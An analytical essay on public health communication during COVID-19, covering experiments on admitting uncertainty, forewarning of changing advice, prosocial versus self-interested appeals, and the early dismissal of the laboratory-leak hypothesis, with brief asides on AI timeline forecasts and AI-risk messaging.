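None of the readers in those experiments later learned that the figure was wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) included that step in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before most people had heard how effective the COVID-19 vaccines were, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine.

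In the confident version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, said there was "a very good chance that it will work for you", and promised that restrictions would end. In the uncertain version, the representative said that the vaccine was 50–70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then imagined looking up the latest research a week later and finding that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

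At first, the two groups were almost equally willing to be vaccinated and trusted the representative almost equally (*d* = 0.01 for both), although Batteux and colleagues had predicted that the uncertain version would do worse. After the bad news, willingness and trust fell in both groups, but they fell further in the group that had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34 for both). That group ended up trusting the representative less (*d* = 0.34). The final gap in willingness to be vaccinated was smaller (*d* = 0.20) and could have been due to chance.

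This experiment distinguishes the harm of changing the message from the harm of having been too confident, which were mixed together in the real reversal on masks. Both groups received the same contradiction, and only the confidence of the first announcement differed. If the groups were about equal in size, the published statistics imply that people who had heard the uncertain version still lost roughly 60% as much trust and willingness as the others. Most of the damage therefore came from the disappointing news itself, so officials who are candid about uncertainty should still expect to lose some trust when the evidence turns against them.

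Unlike the confident announcement, the uncertain one gave a range, explained it, and made softer promises, so the study can't show which of these helped. Both announcements were wrong, but the true figure of 40% was only ten points below the uncertain announcement's range of 50–70%, while it was twenty points from the confident figure. Some of the benefit may have come from lowering people's expectations.

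A larger experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues used a range wide enough to include the later results. In December 2020 they told some of 2,165 people about a confidence interval, a range that allows for statistical error, around the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. This did not undermine belief in the statistics or willingness to take the vaccine. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the interval, people who had seen it kept more of their confidence in the vaccine than those who had not, though again not all of it. Two teams working separately found that disclosing uncertainty did little or no harm at first and some good later, although both studied vaccines in the same few weeks of the pandemic.

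Earlier studies of other kinds of forecast, reviewed by Batteux and colleagues, point in roughly the same direction. When people learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the intelligence forecasts, they found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and blamed them less. Financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty lost trust when their predictions failed, though investors did not withdraw their money. In a study of geological forecasts, expressing uncertainty made no clear difference to credibility after an unlikely event occurred.

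### Persuasion and trust can move in opposite directions

Officials must also decide how openly to discuss known drawbacks. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues tested this in experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, described in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine with specific ones that disclosed either good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

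In this case, persuasion fell and trust rose at the same time. Whether an official sees that as a reason for openness may depend on whether the goal is to vaccinate as many people as possible this month or to keep the public's cooperation for next year. The National Academies' distinction between promoting health and communicating risk also matters here, because a risk communicator would not automatically count lower acceptance as a failure. Some people who learn about a real drawback have good reason to decline, although with an infectious disease, other people bear some of the risk of that decision.

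Openness does not always reduce acceptance. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* describes an experiment with 2,097 British participants. Detailed information about the vaccines, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on their beliefs about effectiveness, their concerns about side effects or their intention to be vaccinated. How much openness reduces acceptance presumably depends on what there is to disclose. The real trial results were very good, so describing them in full gave people little reason to refuse.

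Two other British experiments compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, people trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and were just as willing to be vaccinated. For nuclear power, people trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one were more supportive. A message can therefore change people's minds while seeming less trustworthy, and an organisation that measures only support for its policy would not notice the lower trust.

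In an experiment reported by the University of Copenhagen (2026), people who read a text stressing uncertainty about vaccination trusted the health authority less and were more likely to accept conspiracy theories and other forms of science denial. One of the researchers, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, explains that highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". Such messages misstate how much scientists know, as WHO did in a different way when it denied airborne spread. A health agency following Sandman and Lanard's advice to proclaim uncertainty would therefore have to be selective about what it called uncertain.

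### Measuring early and measuring late

Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested the short-term and later effects of presenting COVID-19 model projections with confidence, using five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Playing down the uncertainty raised short-term support for policies based on the models, but when projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. Criticism of the models by Democratic politicians reduced trust more than criticism by Republicans did.

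*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing projected deaths as a range than after seeing a single number. This differs from what van der Bles and colleagues found for unemployment and migration. One possible reason is that their figures described the present or the recent past, while a projection depends on what people and governments do next. People may also take a wide range as a sign that nobody understands the epidemic, and deaths are a far more frightening subject than unemployment.

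Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they stop measuring at different points. A study that ends after the first message can detect only the drawbacks of admitting uncertainty, because the benefits can't appear until something contradicts the message. Whether admitting uncertainty is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the message is to be contradicted.

Suppose a candid message reduces trust by *c* compared with a confident one if nothing contradicts either of them, but leaves trust higher by *b* if something does. If the probability of a contradiction is *q*, candour does better on average when

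*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

or, rearranged, when *q* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*).

In the study by Batteux and colleagues, people who had heard the uncertain announcement ended up trusting the representative more (*d* = 0.34), which gives a rough value for *b*. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a verbal hedge reduced trust in the source by 0.21. With those figures, admitting uncertainty is better if the chance of a contradiction is above 38%. A range reduced trust by only 0.03, which lowers the threshold to about 8%. The studies used different topics and sources, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, 8% is a low threshold for a firm statement about a new virus, given how much early advice on masks and airborne spread had to change.

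The calculation includes only effects on trust. If a hesitant message makes people delay vaccination while infections are doubling, more people may die, and later gains in trust cannot reverse those deaths. Officials would then have a stronger reason to sound confident about the action they recommend, though they could do so without sounding confident about facts they do not know.

### Telling people that the advice may change

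Forewarning means telling people in advance that advice is likely to change as evidence comes in. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) tested it in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance*. In their first study, 300 people in Canada and the United States read about official COVID-19 guidance. Those whose description emphasised how the guidance had changed thought less of scientists and public health authorities than those whose description emphasised its consistency. In the second study, some of the roughly 1,400 participants also received a short forewarning. Emphasising the changes again lowered opinions of the authorities and made people less willing to take precautions, but not among those who had been forewarned.

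This is a better result than Batteux and colleagues got from expressing uncertainty about a vaccine, but the studies are hard to compare. Gretton and colleagues described changes that had already happened and that many participants presumably knew about. Participants also read the forewarning shortly before they read about the changes. An official's warning may come months before the advice changes, and people may have forgotten it by then.

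A related idea is to present uncertainty as a normal part of science. Han and colleagues (2021) tried this with about 1,500 Americans in the spring of 2020. Messages that expressed uncertainty about the pandemic affected how people thought and felt about the risk, but not what they intended to do. Telling people that such uncertainty was normal reduced these reactions. The approach might also help with the minority who take a range as a sign of incompetence, because they may expect science to be more certain than it is.

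To see how these approaches differ, suppose that a new respiratory virus has appeared and officials have to say how long infected people should stay at home. They have a best estimate of seven days, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to ten. Here are four ways to write the advice:

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Certain | People with the virus stop being infectious after seven days. If you test positive, stay at home for seven days. |
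| Hedged | People with the virus probably stop being infectious after about a week, but it could be somewhat longer or shorter. If you test positive, stay at home for seven days. |
| Ranged | People with the virus stop being infectious after about seven days (between five and ten). If you test positive, stay at home for seven days. |
| Forewarned | People with the virus stop being infectious after about seven days (between five and ten). If you test positive, stay at home for seven days. We expect results from a larger study next month, and may then ask you to stay at home for longer or for less time. |

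All four versions give the same instruction, so none leaves people wondering what to do. The results of van der Bles and colleagues suggest that the hedged version would reduce trust in officials the most on the day they publish the advice, even though it gives people less information than the range does.

Suppose the larger study finds nine days. The certain version was wrong. The hedged version was arguably right, but critics could dispute whether two extra days count as "somewhat longer". Nine days is within the range given in the other two versions, so officials can change the instruction without retracting what they said about the virus. If the study instead finds fourteen days, even the range was wrong, and only readers of the forewarned version had been told to expect a change in the instruction.

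None of these experiments compared all four versions, so the ranking is a prediction. The forewarned version is the longest, and Sandman and Lanard would expect reporters to cut its last sentence first. Officials could reduce that risk by putting a review date in the advice itself, such as "until we review this on 1 May, stay at home for seven days". Naming a specific date or study is probably better than warning generally that everything may change, because a general warning might lead people to wait for the next version before acting.

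### From online surveys to real epidemics

Most of these experiments used online samples, and people who volunteer for paid surveys may be more patient with numbers than the general public. In the study by Batteux and colleagues, 71% of participants were women and the average age was 35, although COVID-19 was most dangerous to older people. Participants also rated how likely they were to be vaccinated, which is easier than making and keeping an appointment. Even if candour protects trust, how much trust changes what people do is a separate question.

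The delays were short or imaginary. Batteux and colleagues asked people to imagine that a week had passed. This could overstate the benefit of candour, because in real life people forget the first announcement and may not notice the contradiction. It could also understate the benefit, because during COVID-19 opponents and journalists repeatedly reminded the public of old statements, as they did with the early clips about masks. People also heard many contradictions over two or three years. An experiment with one contradiction can't show whether a fifth revision does less harm than the first because people are used to it, or more because they have lost patience.

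Some evidence comes from people's reactions to the actual pandemic, but it is weaker at separating cause from effect. Wegwarth and colleagues (2020) showed Germans several versions of a message about the future course of the pandemic, and the versions that spelled out the uncertainty were more popular than the one that presented the figures as certain. But we cannot infer from people's preferences how a message would affect them, since someone who says they want candour may still find a confident speaker more convincing.

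In a later survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, according to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication that they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms. These are people's own explanations for a view they already held, and some would probably have been sceptical whatever officials said. Still, more of them complained about messages they could not understand than about missing information, and giving readers a range would not help them much if they could not understand it.

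*Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media in Ireland, found that changes in scientific statements caused immediate frustration. But numerous articles used the changes to explain that scientific knowledge is provisional, which the researchers think tempered the frustration. If they are right, journalists partly achieved what Han and colleagues attempted in an experiment. The study did not measure whether readers of those articles trusted scientists more than other people did.

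Forecasters of AI also have to explain why they changed their minds. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself during 2027. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then gave median dates of 2028 and 2031 for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, meaning that they thought it 50% likely by then. By January 2026 their medians had moved to late 2030 and early 2035. Some newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the new medians with the single year the forecasters had thought most likely, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026 the forecasters made their medians about a year and a half earlier, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reminded readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, "We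 told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August they reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Then in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and they admitted that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This explains the revision well, because readers can see what changed and how surprised the forecasters were. But in the update's full title they say it looks like the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", and many people will remember that instead of the 35–65%, which will make it easy to quote against the forecasters if 2028 arrives without an intelligence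 explosion.

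## Experiments on "protect yourself" and "protect others" messages

Officials can also choose whether to say that a precaution protects the person who takes it or that it protects other people, which researchers call prosocial framing. The first experiments of the pandemic suggested that "protect others" messages worked better. Later studies mostly found that both messages had small effects and that the difference between them was hard to detect. In a large British trial, however, people who were strongly hesitant about vaccines responded better to hearing about the personal benefits.

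### Why the two appeals might differ

Suppose a person has a probability *q* of catching the virus over the next month, and a precaution would remove a share *s* of that risk. If the virus would kill this person with probability *D*, the precaution lowers their own risk of death by

*s* × *q* × *D*

An infected person also infects *R* others on average. If the virus kills each of them with probability *H*, the precaution prevents this many deaths among them:

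*s* × *q* × *R* × *H*

The benefit to others is therefore *R* × *H* / *D* times the personal benefit. Knock and colleagues estimated an average fatality of about 1% for England in early 2020. With that value for *H* and an *R* of 2.5, the benefit to others is 250 times the personal benefit for a young adult with a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying (a round figure for illustration), and a quarter of the personal benefit for an 80-year-old with a 10% chance of dying.

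The formula leaves out infections further down the chain, which would increase the estimated benefit to others. It also leaves out two factors that would reduce it: young people mostly meet other young people, and some of their contacts would have caught the virus anyway. Even so, an accurate message to a healthy 25-year-old has to focus mainly on the danger to others, so SPI-B's proposal to raise people's sense of personal threat was hard to carry out honestly.

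The personal reason also weakens as other people comply. If everyone else's caution halves *q*, the personal benefit halves while the inconvenience stays the same, so a purely selfish person would take fewer precautions. The benefit to others halves too, but for a young adult it starts out so much larger than the personal benefit that it may still justify the inconvenience.

### A hospital study and the first pandemic experiments

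Before the pandemic, *It's Not All About Me* (Grant and Hofmann, 2011) tested the idea in an American hospital. The two psychologists suspected that doctors and nurses ignore warnings about their own health because they often go without washing their hands and seldom fall ill as a result. They put signs above 66 soap and gel dispensers. Some read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", and others replaced "you" with "patients". Over two weeks, the share of soap or gel that staff used rose from 37% to 54% at dispensers with the "patients" sign. It barely changed at those with the "you" sign or the hospital's own slogan.

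In a second experiment, observers secretly watched staff in eight units of the same hospital. Staff followed the handwashing rules 81% of the time before the "patients" signs went up and 89% afterwards, while the "you" signs made no difference. These experiments are unusually good evidence because they measured real behaviour, but they covered one hospital for a few weeks. The results also may not apply to the public, because doctors and nurses are paid and trained to look after patients, while shoppers have no such duty to the other people in a queue.

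Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, tested the comparison on the public. On 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases, they recruited Americans online and showed them a text and a flier about the virus. One version called it "a serious threat to you", another "a serious threat to your community", and a third mentioned both. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to take precautions such as washing their hands more often and staying at home. The average was 82.5 with the community version and 79.9 with the personal one (*d* = 0.16). Mentioning both threats did no better than mentioning the community alone.

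The advantage had disappeared a month later, in late April, when Jordan and colleagues tested nearly 4,000 more people. All three versions raised intentions by three to four points. The researchers suggest that people's thinking about the virus may have changed as it spread. But they had also rewritten the messages and asked about different precautions, including some for after stay-at-home orders ended, and these changes could also explain the result.

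### How large the effects are

The most recent meta-analysis, *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk* (Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues, 2025), covers 36 randomised trials published up to March 2022, most of them about COVID-19. Its main calculation combines 19 trials that measured intentions to take precautions.

| Message | Effect on intentions (*d*) | 95% range |
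|---|---|---|
| Protect the public | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Protect your loved ones | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Protect yourself | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

An effect of 0.08 means that, about 52% of the time, a random person who saw the message would report stronger intentions than a random person who did not. The estimated effects of the three messages are nearly equal, and Grimani and colleagues rate their confidence in all three estimates as low.

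They still recommend prioritizing prosocial messages, partly because "protect yourself" had no significant effect when they looked at particular precautions, such as masks, separately. This is weak support, because a significant result for one message and a non-significant result for another do not show that the two messages differ. They also point out that 26 of the 36 trials found a positive effect of prosocial messages. But the comparison group in these trials had typically seen no persuasive message at all, so the count mainly shows that a persuasive message works better than none.

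Individual studies disagree on whether one appeal works better than the other. Miyajima and Murakami (2021) repeated the American experiment in Japan and found no difference between the appeals (*Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*). *Framing vaccination as a collective responsibility increases intentions to vaccinate* cites an experiment in which stressing herd protection raised intentions more than stressing personal benefit. In *The Association between Message Framing and Intention to Vaccinate*, a study of hepatitis A vaccination, intention scores were 4.0 after a collective message, 3.9 after an individual one, and 4.0 after no message.

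The differences may be small partly because most people already had both motives. *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction* cites a survey in North America and Europe in which over 80% of respondents said they kept their distance to protect themselves and to protect others. Such people would learn little new from a leaflet that stresses either reason.

### From intentions to behaviour

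In late March 2020, for *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*, Falco and Zaccagni (2021) used the official mailbox of Denmark's public authorities to send people a reminder to stay at home. They asked people about their plans for the next day, then asked in a follow-up survey whether they had gone out the day before. The table covers the 5,310 people in the main analysis. The top row gives percentages for people who got no reminder, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

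| Who the reminder said was at risk | Planned to stay at home | Said they had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| You | +4.4 | +2.9 |
| Your family | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Other people | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| The country's health system | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Nobody named | +2.5 | +3.2 |

Only the "you" and "your family" reminders had statistically significant effects on plans, and no reminder had a significant effect on reported behaviour. The reminders with the largest effects on plans also did not have the largest effects on behaviour. Falco and Zaccagni conclude that intentions did not lead to equivalent action, and 42% of the people who planned to stay at home went out. But their estimates for behaviour are imprecise. The true effect of the "you" reminder could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to almost seven points, so behaviour could have changed as much as plans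 did.

A much larger trial did change behaviour, though it offers less evidence about which appeal to choose. In May 2020 Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues, in *Can a Trusted Messenger Change Behavior when Information is Plentiful?*, worked with the government of the Indian state of West Bengal to text 28 million phone subscribers. About 25 million received a link to a short video by Abhijit Banerjee, a Nobel laureate in economics from the state, and the rest received a link to a government website. In some videos he stressed the virus's harm to the viewer, and in others its harm to everyone. In areas that got a video, the share of surveyed villagers who had travelled outside their village in the previous two days was 7.4 percentage points lower, down from 37%. People also reported 81% more fevers to community health workers, as Banerjee had asked in the videos.

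Banerjee and colleagues detected no difference in how well the two kinds of video worked. They could rule out a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more, about the advantage that prosocial messages had in the American study in March, but could easily have missed a smaller one. Only about 1.1% of recipients watched a video, and the text message was the same for every version, so nearly everyone in the treated areas received identical words. The trial is therefore a poor test of what a trusted person should say, though it is good evidence that such a person can get people's attention.

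Advertising experiments can compare the messages more directly by counting clicks. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* (Çat, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that showed vaccination advertisements to 14.9 million Meta users in six countries between October 2021 and January 2022. "Protect lives in your family" brought more clicks on the sign-up link than an advertisement with no slogan in Taiwan and Turkey, but not in the other four countries. In the United States, "protect your life" and "protect lives in your community" both reduced clicks. Meta controlled who saw which advertisement and does not fully disclose how, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier Facebook experiment that Jordan and colleagues describe, "protect your community" attracted fewer clicks than "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" attracted about as many.

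Çat and colleagues cite trials that recorded vaccinations rather than clicks on a link, and found that text reminders increased them, at least early in a campaign. Wording such as "a shot is waiting for you", which mentions no danger to anyone, seemed to help. Jordan and colleagues cite a field experiment on flu vaccination among high-risk patients in which stressing the benefit to society was ineffective. These results suggest that a health service with a limited budget should prioritize sending reminders over choosing whose safety to mention.

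It is less clear how long the effects last. In West Bengal, reports of fever were still 44% higher in August, three months after a single text message, but the change that Banerjee and colleagues saw in Facebook's location data faded after about two weeks. A Japanese study surveyed people four times and found that its messages had less persistent effects on reported behaviour than on intentions, and that the effects on reported behaviour were sometimes negative.

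### Who responds to which appeal

Healthy people in Denmark hardly responded to any of the reminders, although by the calculation at the start of this section they have the most reason to respond to "protect others". The reminders had a clear effect on reported behaviour only among people in poor health. The most effective one warned them that going out could infect their families, and it raised the share who stayed at home by 17 percentage points, from 20%. Falco and Zaccagni suggest that these people may have been living with others who were also frail, or thinking of the burden their own illness would put on relatives. The result comes from only 603 people in ten groups, so it could be partly due to chance.

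In *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, Ceylan and Hayran (2021) found prosocial messages more persuasive in Turkey and the United States. They are more optimistic about reaching people with little fear of the virus, arguing that prosocial messages suit this group because they create a feeling of joint responsibility.

Vaccination is different because people may see the precaution itself as a danger. *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Freeman, Loe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from early 2021 in which 18,855 British adults each received one of ten short texts. All ten described the vaccines as safe and effective, and nine added other information, such as the benefit to the reader or to other people. None of the additions changed the views of people who were willing to be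 vaccinated or merely doubtful. Among the strongly hesitant, who planned to avoid the vaccine for as long as possible or for ever, the text on personal benefit worked best, lowering average hesitancy by 1.5 points on a scale from 7 to 35.

That is roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, several times the typical effect in the meta-analysis, but the group's average was still 27, which is very hesitant. Texts about protecting others did about one point worse. Adding the collective benefits to the personal one also weakened the message for this audience. Freeman and colleagues think that people preoccupied with a vaccine's risk to themselves weigh it against their own potential benefit. The personal text did not put off anyone else, so officials could have used it for everybody.

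The same team's earlier survey, in October 2020, might have led officials to the opposite choice, because awareness of the collective benefit was the belief most strongly associated with willingness to be vaccinated. Similarly, Jordan and colleagues found that the threat people saw to society predicted their precautions better than the threat they saw to themselves. But stressing the collective benefit may not persuade people who are unwilling, even if those who are already willing tend to believe in it.

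Grimani and colleagues report that older people, women, religious people and those with liberal views were more responsive to prosocial messages. This finding calls for the same caution, because several of the underlying studies found that these groups had stronger intentions overall, not that the messages changed their intentions more.

### When the appeal turns into blame

If a precaution protects others, someone who refuses it can look guilty of harming them. In September 2020 Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, warned young people, "Don't kill your gran." A year later President Joe Biden told unvaccinated Americans, "Your refusal has cost all of us." By then it was clear that vaccinated people could also catch and spread the virus, so the unvaccinated were responsible for only part of the harm.

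In its March 2020 paper, SPI-B listed social disapproval as an option for increasing adherence but warned that it could lead to scapegoating. Blame could also make an epidemic harder to control, because people who expect it have a reason to hide symptoms or refuse to name contacts. West Bengal's government tried to prevent this. Half of the videos in the trial said that ostracising people with COVID-19 was unacceptable and that viewers should report it. Banerjee and colleagues detected no difference in effect between these videos and the others, but so few people watched the videos that a difference would have been hard to detect.

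None of the trials described here compared a blaming message with a plain request, so they cannot show whether blame persuaded people or made them more resistant. The Danish study comes closest. Some participants read that they might infect others if they went out, and some read that they would protect others if they stayed in. Neither message had a significant effect on plans or behaviour, and both were much milder than Hancock's and Biden's statements.

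Warnings about AI rarely come in a "protect yourself" version, because one person can do little to escape an AI catastrophe. In its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but a member of the public who agrees can offer little except political support. Extinction would kill the listener along with everyone else, so "protect yourself" and "protect others" messages partly overlap. Yet a selfish listener still has little reason to act, since one vote or letter almost never decides a policy, and people can benefit from safer AI without having campaigned for it. The Danish study also suggests caution about opinion polls on AI, because telling a pollster that you support regulation is even easier than planning to stay at home. If some people oppose regulation because they expect to lose a tool they rely on at work, the British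 vaccine trial suggests telling them what they would gain from regulation, though political support may not work like vaccination.

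## The laboratory-leak hypothesis: dismissed early, reopened later

In early 2020, one group of prominent scientists condemned doubts about the coronavirus's natural origin as conspiracy theories, and another wrote that no laboratory scenario was plausible. An animal origin was a reasonable best guess at the time, but the evidence could not rule out a laboratory accident, and the question is still unsettled. Experts could have left it open in 2020, since people needed to take the same precautions wherever the virus had come from.

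### Three different claims

People who said the virus "came from a lab" could mean different things. Some claimed someone had designed it as a weapon. Others suspected that a researcher had accidentally caught a virus under study and passed it on. The alternative to both is natural spillover, in which an animal infects a person outside any laboratory, perhaps at a market or on a farm.

A laboratory accident could have happened without genetic engineering. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied bat coronaviruses, and a researcher could have caught an unaltered virus, whose genome would look natural. Evidence that nobody designed the virus therefore counts heavily against the claim that it was a weapon but has almost no bearing on whether this kind of accident happened.

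### The Lancet statement

On 18 February 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 public health scientists in solidarity with their Chinese colleagues. In *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals*, Calisher, Carroll and colleagues (2020) condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that scientists from several countries "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife. They never mentioned a laboratory, and a leaked bat virus would arguably have a natural origin too, but readers widely took the letter as a dismissal of any leak.

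The signatories wrote that they spoke "in one voice", but some of the agreement they cited was not independent of the signatories. One of their references was an early version of a paper on the virus's genome, posted online two days before. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, signed the letter and had also helped start that paper.

They also declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, one of the 27, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had funded and worked with the Wuhan institute for years. He had drafted the letter, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force*. Suryanarayanan's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2*, published by the same campaign group, names four more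 signatories with positions at EcoHealth Alliance, including two board members and an executive vice president. The letter showed only Daszak's connection. It listed three of the others under universities and one under an animal health body.

If the virus had leaked from the institute, EcoHealth Alliance might have shared the blame. Daszak could still have been right, and he probably knew more about Chinese bat coronaviruses than most of the other signatories, but readers needed to know about his stake to decide how much weight to give the letter. In June 2021 the journal added a note acknowledging that readers had questioned the declaration, as Times Higher Education reported.

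Some signatories had changed their position by then. Peter Palese, a microbiologist, wanted a thorough investigation because "a lot of disturbing information has surfaced", and the virologist Bernard Roizman had become convinced that a careless laboratory worker let the virus out, according to UnHerd.

### The argument from the genome

The paper that the signatories had cited, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020), appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March. It examined two notable features of the virus: the part of its spike that attaches to human cells, and the furin cleavage site, a short stretch where an enzyme can cut the spike, which affects how well a virus infects cells.

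The spike attaches well to human cells, but computer models had predicted that a different way of attaching would work best, so a designer relying on those models would probably have chosen something else. The genome also did not match any known "backbone", the existing viral genome into which engineers normally insert changes. Andersen and colleagues concluded that the virus was "not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus".

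Andersen and colleagues considered a laboratory accident separately, noting that the original SARS virus had escaped from laboratories before. A virus can pick up new features when researchers grow it repeatedly in cells or animals, a process called passage. The team thought this an unlikely explanation, partly because viruses in smuggled pangolins already had a nearly identical attachment region. Also, nobody had described a suitable starting virus, and the sugar molecules the team expected to find near the cleavage site suggested that the virus had evolved in an animal with an immune system.

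The absence of a publication is weak evidence because laboratories do not publish everything they do. Brad Wenstrup, a Republican congressman, raised this objection at a hearing transcribed in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover Up* (2023). More importantly, Andersen and colleagues did not discuss an accident with an unaltered virus.

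"The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" nevertheless ended with a very broad conclusion. After stating that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories", it added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". The reason it gave was that all the notable features, including the cleavage site, occurred in related coronaviruses in nature. But the paper had said earlier that no bat or pangolin virus of this family sampled so far had such a site, which had been found only in more distant relatives.

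On 17 April Fauci cited the paper at the White House when a reporter asked whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. According to The Intercept (2023), the paper played a leading role in creating the public impression of a scientific consensus. This was a premature consensus, an apparent expert agreement announced before the evidence can support it.

### What the authors said in private

Kristian Andersen, the lead author, had at first thought the virus was probably engineered. He and other scientists discussed the possibility with Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on a conference call on 1 February 2020. In messages that House Republicans apparently released by accident in 2023, Andersen called an accidental escape "highly likely" and "not some fringe theory". *Fauci Toadies Privately Called Lab Leak Theory 'Highly Likely'* (Mahncke, 2026),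 a hostile opinion article, quotes these words.

His co-author Andrew Rambaut wrote that February that there would be an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that they be content to ascribe the virus to natural processes, since there was no sign of engineering and they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape. According to National Review, Andersen replied that this was "a very reasonable conclusion", though he hated it when politics entered science.

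In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released more than a thousand further pages. His announcement, *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee), says that Andersen put the probability of a laboratory origin at 30%, and that another author, Edward Holmes, put it at 20% and later 10%. Paul's staff contrast these estimates with the paper's claim that nobody had manipulated the virus. This again confuses two separate claims, because someone can be sure that a virus was not engineered and still think there is a 30% chance that it leaked. The estimates conflict with the paper's broader statement that no laboratory scenario was plausible only if Andersen and Holmes still held them when they published the paper, and the announcement does not date them.

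### Testing the authors' defence

Andersen and another author, Robert Garry, defended the paper under oath in July 2023. Andersen said that his early suspicion was based on limited data, and that features he had thought unique soon turned up in related viruses. Wenstrup confronted him with his own email, which described the group's work as trying to disprove any laboratory theory. Andersen replied that scientists test a hypothesis by trying to disprove it, and that the laboratory hypothesis had been his own.

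This is a good answer on engineering, because the pangolin viruses offered a natural explanation for the attachment region, and abandoning a hunch within two weeks is not suspicious when relevant data arrive. But those data did not explain the cleavage site, and they could not distinguish natural spillover from an accident with an unaltered virus. Rambaut had recognised the second problem in his message.

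Garry said that the paper "specifically did not rule out a laboratory origin". Andersen distinguished what is possible from what is plausible, so the authors could accept that a leak was possible without contradicting themselves. Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins* reports that one of them still thought a leak was possible in April 2020, which is not very damaging given that distinction. A 30% chance is harder to defend this way, since few people would call that implausible.

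Pielke, in *The Truth is Never Going to Come Out*, argues that the authors published something they did not believe. The estimates cannot establish that because they are undated. In one troubling message, which Mahncke dates to June 2020, after publication, Andersen said he was uncomfortable about "some smoking(ish) guns". This could mean that his doubts had returned or had never gone away.

Andersen, his co-authors and the signatories of the *Lancet* letter also had reason to fear conspiracy theories. Calisher and colleagues warned that rumours about the origin were threatening scientific cooperation with China, which other countries badly needed. Andersen later received death threats and was named on online "kill lists", which he blames on false stories about the paper. Concern about a weapon theory was a good reason to explain clearly why the virus did not look engineered, but not to dismiss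 a laboratory accident. Dismissing it gave people who believed in a cover-up a real overstatement to point to.

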